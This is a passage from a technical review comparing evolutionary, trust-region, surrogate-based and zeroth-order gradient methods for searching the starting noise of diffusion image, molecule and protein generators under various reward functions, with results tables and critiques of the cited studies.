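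The two evolution strategies did not do well in such short runs. SNES was statistically indistinguishable from best-of-N on ImageReward, and PGPE was worse. However, both raised the median, which matters to a user who wants many good images rather than one.

CoSyNE also used 360 evaluations per prompt, while best-of-N and zero-order search used 240. If rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, 120 more samples would have raised the best-of-N score by about 0.05, a quarter of CoSyNE's lead over it. The effect on zero-order search, which trailed CoSyNE by less, is harder to estimate.

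The comparison with DNO mainly shows that gradient ascent starts slowly. DNO took 15 steps from one starting point, while the other methods could choose among at least 240 images. Jajal and colleagues note that DNO needs more than 100 steps, and Tang and colleagues also ran it for much longer.

On 60 prompts from Open Image Preferences, a collection of detailed prompts with human preferences, the gains varied by model:

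| Model | Best-of-N | Zero-order search | CoSyNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.82 |
| PixArt-α (fast version) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.69 |

ImageReward rarely exceeds 2, so a model that already scores well has less room to improve. That doesn't fully explain why CoSyNE improved PixArt-α less than Stable Diffusion 3, because PixArt-α started with a lower score. Jajal and colleagues suspect that PixArt-α's training made its noise harder to search. Another possible reason is that fast models of this type usually add fresh noise between steps, so the starting noise alone does not determine the image.

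### Do other studies agree?

Several groups have used ImageReward to compare best-of-N, zero-order search and an evolutionary method. The scores are comparable only within a row, because the models and budgets differ between rows.

| Study and model | Images per prompt | Best-of-N | Zero-order | Evolutionary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jajal and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 240 (CoSyNE: 360) | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.61 (CoSyNE) |
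| Schweiger and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 400 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.56 (diagonal CMA-ES) |
| Ma and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev | 96 | 1.58 | 1.50 | – |

The second row is a useful outside check because the model and prompts match those in the main experiment and all methods had the same budget. Diagonal CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that Schweiger and colleagues included as a competitor to their own method, beat both simpler searches even though it started from a mean of zero. That starting point therefore does not ruin every evolution strategy. On a molecule design task, however, diagonal CMA-ES did no better than best-of-N.

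Zero-order search beats best-of-N on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but loses to it on FLUX.1-dev. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods 200 images per prompt on SDXL, and zero-order search scored 1.31, well below best-of-N's 1.54. The results of zero-order search probably depend a lot on the step size and the number of neighbours, which the studies set differently.

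Ye and colleagues' own evolution strategy, which changes only the coarse pattern of the noise, reached 1.62 in the same test. They had found that coarse changes to the noise reshape the image, while fine changes of the same magnitude have almost no visible effect. Their method uses a wavelet transform to separate the coarse pattern from the fine detail, then freezes the detail and searches over the coarse pattern. This reduces the search to 1/256 of the numbers, or 256 dimensions for SDXL.

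In each round, the method draws candidates from a Gaussian, adds them to a pool and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then moves the Gaussian's mean and spread towards those of the candidates it kept. Since 255/256 of the noise stays fixed, the vector remains close to the shell even if the searched part shrinks to zero.

In an experiment with the aesthetic score, the method scored 6.49 when it searched only the coarse pattern of the noise and 5.96 when it searched all the noise. Random search over the coarse pattern scored 6.28, so both the choice of space and the evolution strategy contributed. Searching a random subspace of the same size scored only 5.66, so reducing the number of dimensions helps only if the remaining ones affect the image.

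### Longer runs and a strange baseline

Jajal and colleagues also ran searches for 50 steps. At similar runtime, CoSyNE reached an ImageReward score of 1.78, compared with 1.72 for SVDD, which selects among unfinished samples and so needs access to the denoising steps. Zero-order search reached 1.66. CoSyNE reached 1.57 with a population of only 10, so its narrow lead over SVDD depends on a large enough population.

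Best-of-N scored 1.37 with 2,500 samples in this comparison, which is hard to explain because it scored 1.49 with 240 samples in the test on Open Image Preferences. With the same prompts, model and settings, more samples should never lower the expected best score. A bell curve fitted to the earlier results predicts about 1.7 for 2,500 samples, or somewhat less because ImageReward levels off near 2.

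Jajal and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two tests may have used different prompts or sampler settings, or one of the figures may be wrong. Chance alone is unlikely to account for the difference, because the average over 60 prompts is around 0.3 below the predicted value and has a standard error of about 0.07.

CoSyNE's result with the population of 10 is also lower than expected, since 15 steps with a population of 16 gave 1.69 in the earlier test. Harder prompts or different settings in the 50-step comparison could explain this. In that case, CoSyNE's lead over SVDD could still be real, but the best-of-N figure would not be a reliable measure of how much evolution adds.

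Jajal and colleagues expect gradient-based methods to outperform their evolutionary search given enough time. They recommend their approach for short runs on limited hardware rather than for well-funded work such as drug discovery. In their 50-step curves, CoSyNE improves fastest early on and then gains little, while SNES and PGPE need more steps to overtake the simpler searches.

### Memory and running time

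Evolutionary search needs much less memory than DNO because it only runs the generator forwards. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it used 55–76% less memory. DNO ran out of memory on an 80 GB graphics card when it optimised 16 images at once. Each step of evolutionary search was also 3.5 to 5.5 times as fast as a DNO step when both worked on the same number of images.

These savings depend on the user wanting many images. DNO improves each image separately, and its memory use for a single image is moderate, at under 15 GB according to Tang and colleagues. An evolutionary search has to generate a whole population even if the user wants only one image, although it can do so in small batches, which takes longer but uses less memory.

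The evolutionary methods used up to 1.5 times as much memory as best-of-N and zero-order search, and took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long per step. The population itself takes little memory, since 16 noise vectors for Stable Diffusion 1.5 amount to about 1 MB. Schweiger and colleagues found that their evolution strategy used only slightly more memory and time than best-of-N (15.68 GB versus 15.62 GB, and 227 seconds per prompt versus 208).

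### Populations of near-copies

CoSyNE has a high median score, but the images in its population become more alike as the search continues. Jajal and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the rewards started high and soon dropped sharply. In their examples, CoSyNE's final images for a prompt often look nearly the same, on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.

Selection causes much of this. The best candidate wins every tournament it enters, so in a population of 16 it is chosen as the parent one time in eight with tournaments of two, and half the time with tournaments of eight. Its noise values then spread quickly through the population, and crossover between near-copies produces little new. Jajal and colleagues tested tournaments of two, four and eight, and the variation in rewards disappeared faster with larger ones.

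The rewards under SNES stayed moderately varied throughout, and its images lost diversity less often, which may be why it kept improving in longer runs. Variation in reward is only a rough indicator of image diversity, though, because two very different images can have the same score.

A genetic algorithm can also preserve more variety. He and colleagues combine tournaments and elites with their length-preserving mutation, and they evolve unfinished images as well as the starting noise. In a small test with ten images for each of ten prompts, the average CLIP distance between images was 1.34 for their method and 0.62 for best-of-N. The method requires access to the denoising steps.

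### Near-blank images and safety filters

In Jajal and colleagues' experiments, PGPE searching over transformations produced the smallest files, averaging 18.3 kB, less than half of CoSyNE's 38.7 kB. The researchers found that many of the images were nearly blank or a single colour and left out what the prompt had asked for, which they call reward hacking.

The reward caused the problem because it measured only file size, and a blank picture makes a very small file. The better a search optimises this reward, the worse its pictures will tend to be. Keeping the noise at the right length did not prevent this. Adding a score for how well the image matches the prompt would penalise blank images, but the search could then exploit errors in that score too.

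Jajal and colleagues cite safety constraints as one reason to align diffusion models, but none of their four objectives is a safety filter. ImageReward comes closest, because the people who rated its training images considered harmlessness along with visual quality and the match to the prompt. It combines all three in a single score, so a higher score does not show that an image is safer.

A pass-or-fail filter would also give an evolutionary search very little information. If all 16 candidates fail, they all score zero, so selection is random and the evolution strategy's update is zero. Once one passes, a user who wants a single image can stop. For a prompt whose images pass 2% of the time, the first generation has a 28% chance of containing a passing image, the same as 16 plain retries. Evolution could help if the filter returned its underlying score, because the search could then prefer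 images closer to passing. But it would also favour unsafe images that the filter rates as safer than they are.

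## Searching the noise when each evaluation is expensive

Evolutionary search suits scores that are fast and nearly free to compute. If the score comes from a slow simulation or a judge that charges per image, a user may be able to run only a few hundred evaluations. Schweiger and colleagues designed trust-region search (TRS) for this case. TRS needs the same access as evolutionary search.

### How trust-region search spends its budget

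On Stable Diffusion 1.5, each search had 400 evaluations per prompt and used them as follows:

1. Draw 80 random noise vectors (20% of the budget), then generate and score their images.
2. Make the best 15 vectors the centres of 15 regions. Each region is a cube around its centre with a side length of 0.8, so a number in the noise can move by up to 0.4 in either direction.
3. Create 20 new candidates, one or two per region. For each candidate, pick a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and change each number in the centre with that probability.
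4. Score the candidates. If a region has beaten its own best score three times in a row, multiply its side length by 1.5, up to a maximum of 2.4. After three failures in a row, divide it by 1.5, down to a minimum of 0.05. A region that keeps failing at the minimum gets its original side length back.
5. Move the centres to the 15 best vectors that any region has found so far, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

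Changing only some of the numbers keeps the vector close to the noise shell. When Schweiger and colleagues changed every number, the images became visibly noisy once the side length passed about 1.6. When they changed only 5% of the numbers, images stayed coherent up to a side length of 6.4. The vector length is almost the same at both limits, rising from 128 to about 141 in the first case and about 138 in the second. TRS therefore lowers the share of numbers it may change as a region grows. Small changes to the vector's length also add up over many rounds. Schweiger and colleagues mention rescaling candidates to the usual length, but their algorithm listing omits this step.

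### One region over three rounds

Suppose again that the noise has only four numbers and that the search has two regions. One is centred at (1.2, −0.5, 0.8, −1.3), where the score is 0.90. In this example, the side length changes after one success or failure instead of after three, so that three rounds can show both growth and shrinkage. The scores are invented.

| Round | Side length | Candidate | Score | Result |
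|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | (**1.5**, −0.5, **0.6**, −1.3) | 1.05 | Success: the centre moves here and the side grows to 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | (1.5, **0.0**, 0.6, **−1.7**) | 0.70 | Failure: the centre stays and the side shrinks to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | (1.5, −0.5, **0.3**, −1.3) | 0.98 | Failure: the side shrinks to 0.53 |

Bold marks the numbers that changed. In round 2, the larger side length allows a change of 0.5, which the original side length would have ruled out. In round 3, the other region yields two vectors that score 1.20 and 1.10. The centre that scores 1.05 is no longer among the best two, so its region moves to one of the new vectors and continues there with a side length of 0.53.

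Zero-order search is close to a special case with one region, a fixed step size and one warm-up round. With several regions, a poor starting point matters less because the search can abandon it.

### Results on images

The image experiments used the 200 DrawBench prompts, two generators and two learned preference scores. The scores take little compute, so the cap on evaluations only simulates an expensive judge.

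| Method | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SDXL-Lightning, ImageReward | SDXL-Lightning, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1.44 | 0.302 | 1.54 | 0.324 |
| Zero-order search | 1.50 | 0.313 | 1.59 | 0.332 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 1.56 | 0.319 | **1.67** | **0.344** |
| TRS, fixed side length | 1.60 | 0.318 | 1.64 | 0.333 |
| TRS | **1.62** | **0.322** | 1.66 | 0.340 |

Schweiger and colleagues write that TRS beat every baseline across generators and rewards, but in their results diagonal CMA-ES scored slightly higher on SDXL-Lightning. The differences are small and reported without error bars, so the two methods are best regarded as equal on that model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the closest competitor, a tree search over unfinished samples, reached 1.59 on ImageReward but took about four times as long as TRS.

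The adaptive side length, which gives the method its name, adds little. TRS with a fixed side length scored 1.60 on ImageReward, compared with 1.50 for zero-order search, so most of the gain must come from the longer warm-up, the multiple centres and the partial changes.

The ablations are consistent with this. Moving all centres to the best vectors found anywhere worked better than keeping the regions separate. Using very few regions gave worse results, while any moderate number up to the batch size worked about equally well. A warm-up of 10–20% of the budget was best, and a somewhat longer one did little harm. Schweiger and colleagues tried 12 combinations of initial side length and share of numbers changed on 55 prompts, and the average ImageReward stayed between 1.62 and 1.69. This robustness matters in practice because a user who can run only one search cannot tune the settings first.

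TRS does need a deterministic sampler. With fresh noise at every step, its ImageReward score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 1.62 to 1.52.

### Results on molecules and proteins

Schweiger and colleagues generated small molecules with EquiFM, a flow-matching model that starts from 291 random numbers. The objective was to match randomly chosen target values for three or six chemical properties, such as the dipole moment. Pretrained networks predicted the properties, and the error was the average distance from the targets.

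The score in the protein experiment took more computation. The model Proteina generated a protein backbone of 50 or 100 residues (the units of a protein chain). A second network proposed an amino-acid sequence for the backbone, and ESMFold, a network with 3 billion parameters, predicted how that sequence would fold. The reward was e^(−d), where d is the deviation between the generated and predicted structures in ångströms. Each search used 160 evaluations.

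| Method | Error, 3 properties | Error, 6 properties | Protein reward, 50 residues | Protein reward, 100 residues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Best-of-N | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Zero-order search | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| TRS, fixed side length | 0.42 | **0.55** | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| TRS | **0.39** | **0.55** | **0.65** | **0.45** |

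TRS had the best result in every column, with the same settings throughout except for the batch size and the number of regions. But best-of-N alone achieves most of the improvement over the original model. A protein is usually called designable if its deviation is below 2 ångströms, which is equivalent to a reward above 0.135, and the average best-of-N rewards are already well above that.

The molecules TRS found stayed chemically plausible, with 86% stable compared with 88% from the original model. A gradient-based method, OC-Flow, produced only 68% stable molecules and had larger errors than best-of-N. Schweiger and colleagues suspect that the gradients for different properties conflicted. OC-Flow also took only five optimisation steps from a single starting point, so the comparison doesn't show how well a gradient-based method would do with a longer search.

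Proteins of 50 residues became less varied under every search. A simpler way to raise the protein reward is to use a stochastic sampler with reduced noise, which brought best-of-N to 0.66, about the same as TRS with the deterministic sampler. However, 68% of the proteins from best-of-N fell into one structural cluster, compared with 18% for TRS. A laboratory that wants several different candidates to test therefore has more reason to choose TRS for its diversity than for its reward.

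### No objective was a safety constraint

In a workshop version, Schweiger and colleagues call TRS "constraint-agnostic" and recommend it for expensive, imperfect rewards such as stand-ins for human judgement and physical constraints. But the experiments covered only image preferences, chemical properties and protein designability, and included no safety filter or hard constraint on the samples.

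A pass-or-fail filter would give TRS as little guidance as it gives an evolutionary search, and the shrinking rule would add to the problem. Every round counts as a failure until a candidate passes, so after 15 rounds without a pass, the side length would have shrunk from 0.8 to about 0.1. TRS would then be sampling ever closer to images that the filter had blocked. Fresh random draws would use the budget better.

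### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

When scores are expensive, it is natural to fit a cheap model to past scores and use it to decide what to try next. Such a model is called a surrogate, and the usual choice is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar inputs have similar scores, with a function k, the kernel, measuring the similarity. After scores y for inputs X, its prediction for a new input x is

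μ(x) = k(x, X) · (K + τ²I)⁻¹ · y

where K holds the similarities between all past inputs, τ² is the variance of the noise in the scores and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past scores, and the process also gives its uncertainty σ(x). Suppose scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and one noiseless past sample scored 0.8. A new sample with a similarity of 0.9 to it gets a prediction of 0.72 with an uncertainty of 0.44. At a similarity of 0.1, the prediction is 0.08 and the uncertainty 0.99. Bayesian optimisation uses both numbers to choose the next evaluation, for instance by maximising μ + λσ. With λ = 0.5 it would choose the similar sample here, and with λ = 2 the unfamiliar one.

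TRS is based on TuRBO, a Bayesian optimisation method, but Schweiger and colleagues left out the surrogate. They say surrogates did not "contribute meaningfully" because scores vary too irregularly across the noise space to predict from a small number of evaluations. Their ablations don't include a version with a surrogate, so the size of the effect of removing it is unknown.

The geometry of the noise space makes these findings plausible. Random noise vectors for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are all about 181 apart, typically varying by less than 1%. A model with a distance-based kernel therefore treats them all as almost equally similar and predicts nearly the same score for every new draw. Random changes around a centre are also almost at right angles to one another, so 400 scores reveal little about the next direction in a space of 16,384 dimensions.

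### Fast Direct: a surrogate for finished samples

*Fast Direct* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) fits the Gaussian process to finished samples instead of noise. For images, the input is the compressed picture before decoding. The method generates an image, uses the Gaussian process to find the direction in which the predicted score rises, and adds a multiple of that direction to the starting noise and the noise at every later step. It then rescales each noise vector to its previous length and generates again. The generator needs no backward pass, but the user must be able to set the noise at every step.

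Surprisingly, a direction computed for finished images also works for noise, and Tan and colleagues have no theory to explain why. In a simpler test, they replaced the surrogate's direction with the difference between a chosen target picture and the current image. The generator's output moved towards the target, and it was still a clear, similar picture when they added heavy noise to the target. An inaccurate surrogate may therefore be good enough.

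The main test used SDXL-Lightning and 12 prompts that it usually got wrong, such as "Seven red apples arranged in a circle". Gemini 1.5 Flash, a paid service, rated each image's match to its prompt from 1 to 5. After 50 rounds of 32 images, the average rating was close to 5 for all 12 prompts. Gemini's ratings were both the objective and the measure of success, although the printed images also mostly fit their prompts.

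Tan and colleagues then gave three fine-tuning methods, DDPO, DPOK and D3PO, 200 rounds each on three prompts. Fast Direct overtook DDPO after 20 rounds on average and DPOK after 23. The paper gives 30 rounds for D3PO, but that appears to be the sum of the three results (10, 4 and 16), not their average. The comparison did not include best-of-N.

Fast Direct is also practical for paid judges because its fitted surrogate can be reused. For objectives such as file size and aesthetic score, Tan and colleagues fitted the surrogate on prompts for 45 animals, then used it to steer images of 16 other animals without requesting new scores.

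In a molecule experiment, Fast Direct improved simulated binding to six proteins and needed 11 to 44 times fewer rounds than fine-tuning. But this version steered every new sample towards the best one found so far, without a Gaussian process. Tan and colleagues don't compare the two versions on the same task, so it is unclear how much the Gaussian process contributed to the image results.

### Cheap scores or cheap images

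Schweiger and colleagues also ran Fast Direct on DrawBench with Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it scored 1.35 on ImageReward, below best-of-N at 1.44. They and Tan and colleagues may disagree largely because the two groups counted different things.

Fast Direct regenerates its images once in the first round, twice in the second and 50 times in the fiftieth, but requests scores only at the end of each round. A full run therefore scores 1,600 images and generates

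32 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 40,800

This took about 6.4 hours per prompt. Schweiger and colleagues gave each method the same amount of generation, which limited Fast Direct to six rounds of 20 images. Those rounds require generating 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 6) = 420 images, but the published algorithm would score only 120 of them, so the surrogate has little to learn from.

Their comparison is fair if generating an image is the main expense, and in that case it favours TRS or even best-of-N. If the judge is much more expensive than the generator, a fair comparison would give each method the same number of scores, which neither group did for Fast Direct and TRS.

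### BREAD: a surrogate that guides the sampler

*High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (Hu, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) introduces BREAD, a method that uses far fewer scores. It starts with 20 scored samples and adds one per round for about 30 rounds. Its Gaussian process uses a short description of each sample: 768 CLIP features for an image, 256 features for a drug molecule, or 21 control settings for a fusion reactor.

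At each denoising step, BREAD computes the clean estimate, extracts its features and uses the surrogate to predict the score. It then follows the gradient of μ + λσ back through the features and the denoising network. This resembles Na and colleagues' safety guidance, with a fitted surrogate in place of the safety function. The backward pass requires access to the generator's weights, although the reward can be a black box.

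One prompt was for an image of a girl who finds a giant sunflower blocking a hallway. The unguided image scored 0.31 on ImageReward, and guidance with the true gradient gave 1.61. BREAD reached 1.75 in its 11th round. A second version of BREAD, which aims for a chosen target score, reached 1.29 in its 21st round. In Hu and colleagues' averages over ten trials for each task, BREAD performed about as well as guidance with the true gradient.

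The image tests covered only a few prompts, and one objective favoured the Gaussian process surrogate. That objective measured artistic style by the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a painting, and the surrogate received the same kind of CLIP features as input. ImageReward is a harder test, as is the simulated binding of drug molecules, where BREAD also beat the baselines.

In the fusion task, BREAD looked for settings that keep a simulated plasma in a desirable state. It did as well as guidance that uses the true gradient, but the detector that recognised this state was right only 72% of the time on simulated data. Hu and colleagues leave constraints to future work, so they did not test BREAD's safety.

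One baseline in the same experiments, which can be used without access to the model's weights, generated ten ordinary samples per round and used the Gaussian process only to choose which one to score. BREAD consistently found better samples than this baseline, particularly where the original model rarely produced good ones. The gradient through the generator therefore accounts for much of BREAD's success.

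### Search space, dimension or access?

The number of inputs alone cannot explain why surrogates helped in some studies and not in TRS. Fast Direct's Gaussian process helped even though it takes 65,536 numbers per image, four times as many as the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5. But finished images resemble each other in ways that random noise vectors don't. Fast Direct also proves that, for the kernels it uses, the surrogate's gradient is always a combination of the current sample and past ones. With a few hundred past samples, the gradient is confined to a few hundred dimensions.

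*Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* (Willis, Duckworth and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that a Gaussian process can work in the noise space if it searches only a small part of it. The method, O³, mixes fixed noise vectors using weights whose squares add up to 1. For example, 0.6 times one vector plus 0.8 times another stays on the noise shell, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Mixing 3, 9 or 90 vectors leaves 2, 8 or 89 dimensions to search.

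In the image test, the generator received only the prompt "A vehicle", while the score measured how well the image matched a hidden, more specific description. Bayesian optimisation clearly beat best-of-N in all three spaces, with 100 evaluations in the two smaller ones and 1,000 in the largest, but did not beat it when the mixtures could leave the shell. In the smallest spaces, random search did nearly as well as Bayesian optimisation, so the surrogate became useful only as the number of dimensions grew.

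The gains on proteins depended on the task. Willis and colleagues steered the structure model Boltz-2 towards one known shape of a protein. With 100 evaluations, O³ reached a similarity of about 0.68 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.65 for best-of-N. They also used RFdiffusion to design proteins of 600 residues. After 200 evaluations, the median best-of-N run had found no successful designs, while the median run in a space of 24 mixed noise vectors had found seven. That search used CMA-ES, so the smaller space can help even without a surrogate.

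These results suggest that a surrogate fails in the full noise space because a few hundred scores cannot cover so many unrelated directions. A surrogate can work once the search has fewer directions to cover, and the ways to reduce their number depend on what the user can access.

| Method | Input to the Gaussian process | Scores per search | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O³ | 2 to 89 mixing weights | 100 to 1,000 | Starting noise |
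| Fast Direct | Compressed finished image | 1,600 | Noise at every step |
| BREAD | 21 to 768 features | About 50 | Weights of the generator |

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead uses a person's feedback to search over ways of warping the generator's self-attention features during part of the sampling process. This also requires access to the generator's internals. For a user who controls only the starting noise, the practical choice is between O³ and TRS. O³ can reach only images generated from mixtures of its chosen vectors. TRS can move anywhere in the noise space, but it uses past scores only to identify the best points and to track whether its regions are improving.

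## Estimating the missing gradient from scores

Fast Direct and BREAD obtain a gradient by fitting a model to past scores. Zeroth-order gradient estimation instead estimates it from a handful of new scores, without fitting a model. Tang and colleagues use this technique to extend Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), their method of gradient ascent on the noise, to rewards without a derivative.

### From score changes to a direction

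Take a noise vector z and a random direction ξ made of Gaussian numbers. Move z a small distance along ξ and score the new image. Much like the update of an evolution strategy, the estimate weights each direction by the change in score and averages over n directions:

ĝ = average of [(r(M(z + μξ)) − r(M(z))) / μ] · ξ

where μ sets the size of the step. Suppose z has only two numbers and the true gradient, which the user doesn't know, is (2, 1). With μ = 0.1, four random directions might give:

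| Direction ξ | Change in score | Change ÷ 0.1, times ξ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.3) | +0.27 | (3.24, 0.81) |
| (−0.4, 1.1) | +0.03 | (−0.12, 0.33) |
| (0.6, −0.9) | +0.03 | (0.18, −0.27) |
| (−1.0, −0.5) | −0.25 | (2.50, 1.25) |

The last column averages (1.45, 0.53), which is shorter than the true gradient but points within 7 degrees of it. The fourth direction lowered the score, but it helps as much as the first because a drop in one direction implies a rise in the opposite one.

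The method works because, for a small μ, the change in score divided by μ is close to g·ξ, where g is the true gradient. The entries of ξ are independent with variance 1, so the average of (g·ξ)ξ over many directions is g. Subtracting the current score leaves this average unchanged but greatly reduces the estimate's variance. Without the subtraction, an aesthetic score of 6.5 would multiply every direction by about 6.5/μ, and the resulting noise would hide the small score differences that depend on g.

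Despite the similar name, this differs from zero-order search, which keeps only the best neighbour. The estimate uses every neighbour, including the bad ones.

### The cost of dimension

Two dimensions make the problem look easy. To see what happens in d dimensions, take a linear reward whose gradient g has length 1, and split the estimate into a part along g and a part at right angles to it. The part along g averages (g·ξ)², so it is about 1. Each of the other d − 1 coordinates should be zero, but with n samples it has a random error with variance of about 1/n. Together these errors have a squared length of about d/n, which gives

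cosine between estimate and true gradient ≈ 1/√(1 + d/n) = √(n/(n + d))

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with d = 16,384, 16 samples give a cosine of about 0.03 (1/32), the same as for an evolution strategy. Using 400 samples for a single estimate raises it to 0.15. Reaching 0.5 takes about 5,500 samples, and reaching 0.9 takes about 70,000.

On a linear reward, the gain from a step along the estimated gradient is a fraction of the gain from an equally long step along the true gradient, and that fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. With 16 samples it is about 3%, roughly twice the 1.4% expected from moving the same distance towards the best of the 16 neighbours. The errors of successive estimates point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so a long run can make progress even though each step gains little.

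The gradient estimate is much more accurate when the search covers fewer dimensions. Ye and colleagues search 256 dimensions of coarse noise on SDXL, where an estimate from 16 samples would have a cosine similarity of 0.24 with the part of the gradient that lies in those dimensions.

### Three ways to estimate the gradient in DNO

When the reward is differentiable, DNO takes its gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each number it updates. Tang and colleagues prove that a small enough step raises the average reward if r(M(z)) is smooth.

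DNO adjusts the starting noise and the noise that the stochastic sampler adds at all 50 steps. One particular choice of added noise makes the stochastic sampler equivalent to a deterministic one, so the best image DNO can reach by adjusting all the noise is at least as good as the best it can reach by adjusting the starting noise alone. Adjusting all the noise also raised the reward faster in experiments. Using fewer sampling steps helps when time is short. After one minute, the aesthetic score reached 6.77 with 20 steps and 5.75 with 50.

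Extra dimensions add little computation to backpropagation, which returns every derivative in one pass, but an estimate needs more samples to stay as accurate. Fifty steps' worth of noise is about 819,000 numbers, and an estimate from 16 samples in that space has a cosine similarity of only 0.004 with the true gradient. The three variants of DNO for non-differentiable rewards differ in how much of the chain from noise to reward they estimate.

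**Estimating through the whole generator.** The simplest variant, ZO-SGD, applies the formula above to the noise and treats the generator and the reward as one black box. It needs no backward pass, but it must estimate the gradient in all 819,000 dimensions.

**Hybrid-1.** By the chain rule, the gradient is J(z)ᵀ · ∇r(x). If only the judge is closed, the open generator supplies the product with J exactly, so Hybrid-1 estimates only ∇r(x). It adds small random noise to the finished sample x, scores the results and averages the directions as before. To carry this estimate H back to the starting noise, Hybrid-1 takes the dot product of H and the generated sample, then backpropagates from it while holding H fixed. The estimate of ∇r is still very rough because the finished sample has at least as many numbers as the starting noise.

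**Hybrid-2.** Hybrid-1 shows the judge images with random noise on them, which no generator would normally produce. Hybrid-2 instead perturbs the noise z, generates new images and compares them with the current one:

H = average of (r(x′) − r(x)) · (x′ − x), where x′ = M(z + μξ)

Suppose one new image scores 0.2 higher than the current image and another scores 0.1 lower. H then points towards the first image and, half as strongly, away from the second. The backward pass computes how to change the noise to move the image in that direction. The judge scores only images that the generator made from almost ordinary noise.

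Tang and colleagues state that H is approximately proportional to ∇r(x), which seems too strong. For small μ, x′ − x is close to μJξ, so the average is approximately μ²JJᵀ∇r(x). This is proportional to ∇r(x) only if the generator responds equally strongly in every direction. The average still points uphill, since its inner product with ∇r(x) is μ²|Jᵀ∇r(x)|², which cannot be negative, but it gives extra weight to the changes that the generator makes most readily. This may partly explain why Hybrid-2 works well. If most changes to the noise affect the image in a limited number of ways, the estimate has fewer directions to cover than the dimension suggests.

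### JPEG size and a hidden aesthetic score

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,000 random seeds and two rewards: JPEG file size, and the aesthetic predictor with its gradient withheld. Tang and colleagues used 16 samples for ZO-SGD, 8 for Hybrid-1 and 4 for Hybrid-2, so that an update took about the same time with each variant.

Hybrid-2 was clearly the fastest on both rewards and reached the best final scores. ZO-SGD was the slowest on both, even though its curve shows the best score so far, because the current score fluctuated too much to plot. Hybrid-2's lead would be larger with a judge that charges per image, because it needs only 5 scores per update, including the current image's, compared with 9 for Hybrid-1 and 17 for ZO-SGD.

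Hybrid-1 did poorly on the aesthetic score. The aesthetic predictor learned from real pictures, so its scores for pictures with added random noise are little help in finding changes that would improve a clean one. JPEG size doesn't have this problem, because the compression algorithm gives a correct file size for any array of pixels. Safety classifiers and human raters are more like the aesthetic predictor, so Hybrid-1 is a poor choice for most objectives that concern what a picture shows.

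All three were much slower than the true gradient. Tang and colleagues say the true gradient needed "substantially fewer steps" on the aesthetic score, but they give no ratio. Some of the difference comes from the learning rate, which they had to cut from 0.01 to 0.001 for the estimated gradients because the larger value could make the optimisation diverge. They also left out DNO's regularizer, which keeps the noise typical, so the final scores don't show how many of the images were still good.

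Both hybrids work with a closed judge but not with a closed generator, because they backpropagate through every sampling step and so need the generator's weights. ZO-SGD doesn't need the weights, but it does need control of the noise, so none of the three would work on a service that accepts only a prompt and a seed.

### When more candidates are cheaper

A better estimate is worth having only if no other use of the same computation would achieve more. Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) test this directly in *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*. Their method, UniCoDe, keeps four unfinished images, regularly moves each one along the gradient of the reward, and continues mostly with the more promising ones. The baseline, CoDe, selects among candidates in the same way but uses no gradients.

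For JPEG size, they estimated the gradient with a two-sided formula, which compares the scores after a step forwards and a step backwards along each random direction. This cancels the error from the reward's curvature but requires two scores per direction. The table gives rewards and times as multiples of those for plain Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Aesthetic reward | Time | JPEG reward | Time |
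|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDe, 4 candidates | 1.08 | 22 | 1.68 | 5 |
| CoDe, 40 candidates | 1.19 | 180 | 3.22 | 46 |
| UniCoDe, 4 candidates | 1.60 (true gradient) | 37 | 3.22 (estimated gradient) | 239 |

The estimated gradient was informative, since it nearly doubled the JPEG reward that four candidates achieved without it. But increasing the candidates from 4 to 40 without the gradient gave the same improvement in a fifth of the time. With the true gradient of the aesthetic score, however, UniCoDe beat 40 candidates in a fifth of the time. Goyal and colleagues conclude that selecting among candidates is more practical for non-differentiable rewards, and attribute the noisy estimates to the high dimension of images.

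Their result applies to one reward and one estimator, which perturbed samples directly, as Hybrid-1 does. Nobody has run the same comparison with Hybrid-2.

### Estimators from 2026

Newer methods vary something other than the whole noise vector or the finished picture. *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes steps along the noise shell. *Slowly Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Bu and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the unfinished sample at every denoising step. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works with models that generate symbols, such as the letters of a DNA sequence.

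| Method | Access to the generator | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD | Noise at every step | 17 per update |
| Hybrid-1 | Weights | 9 per update |
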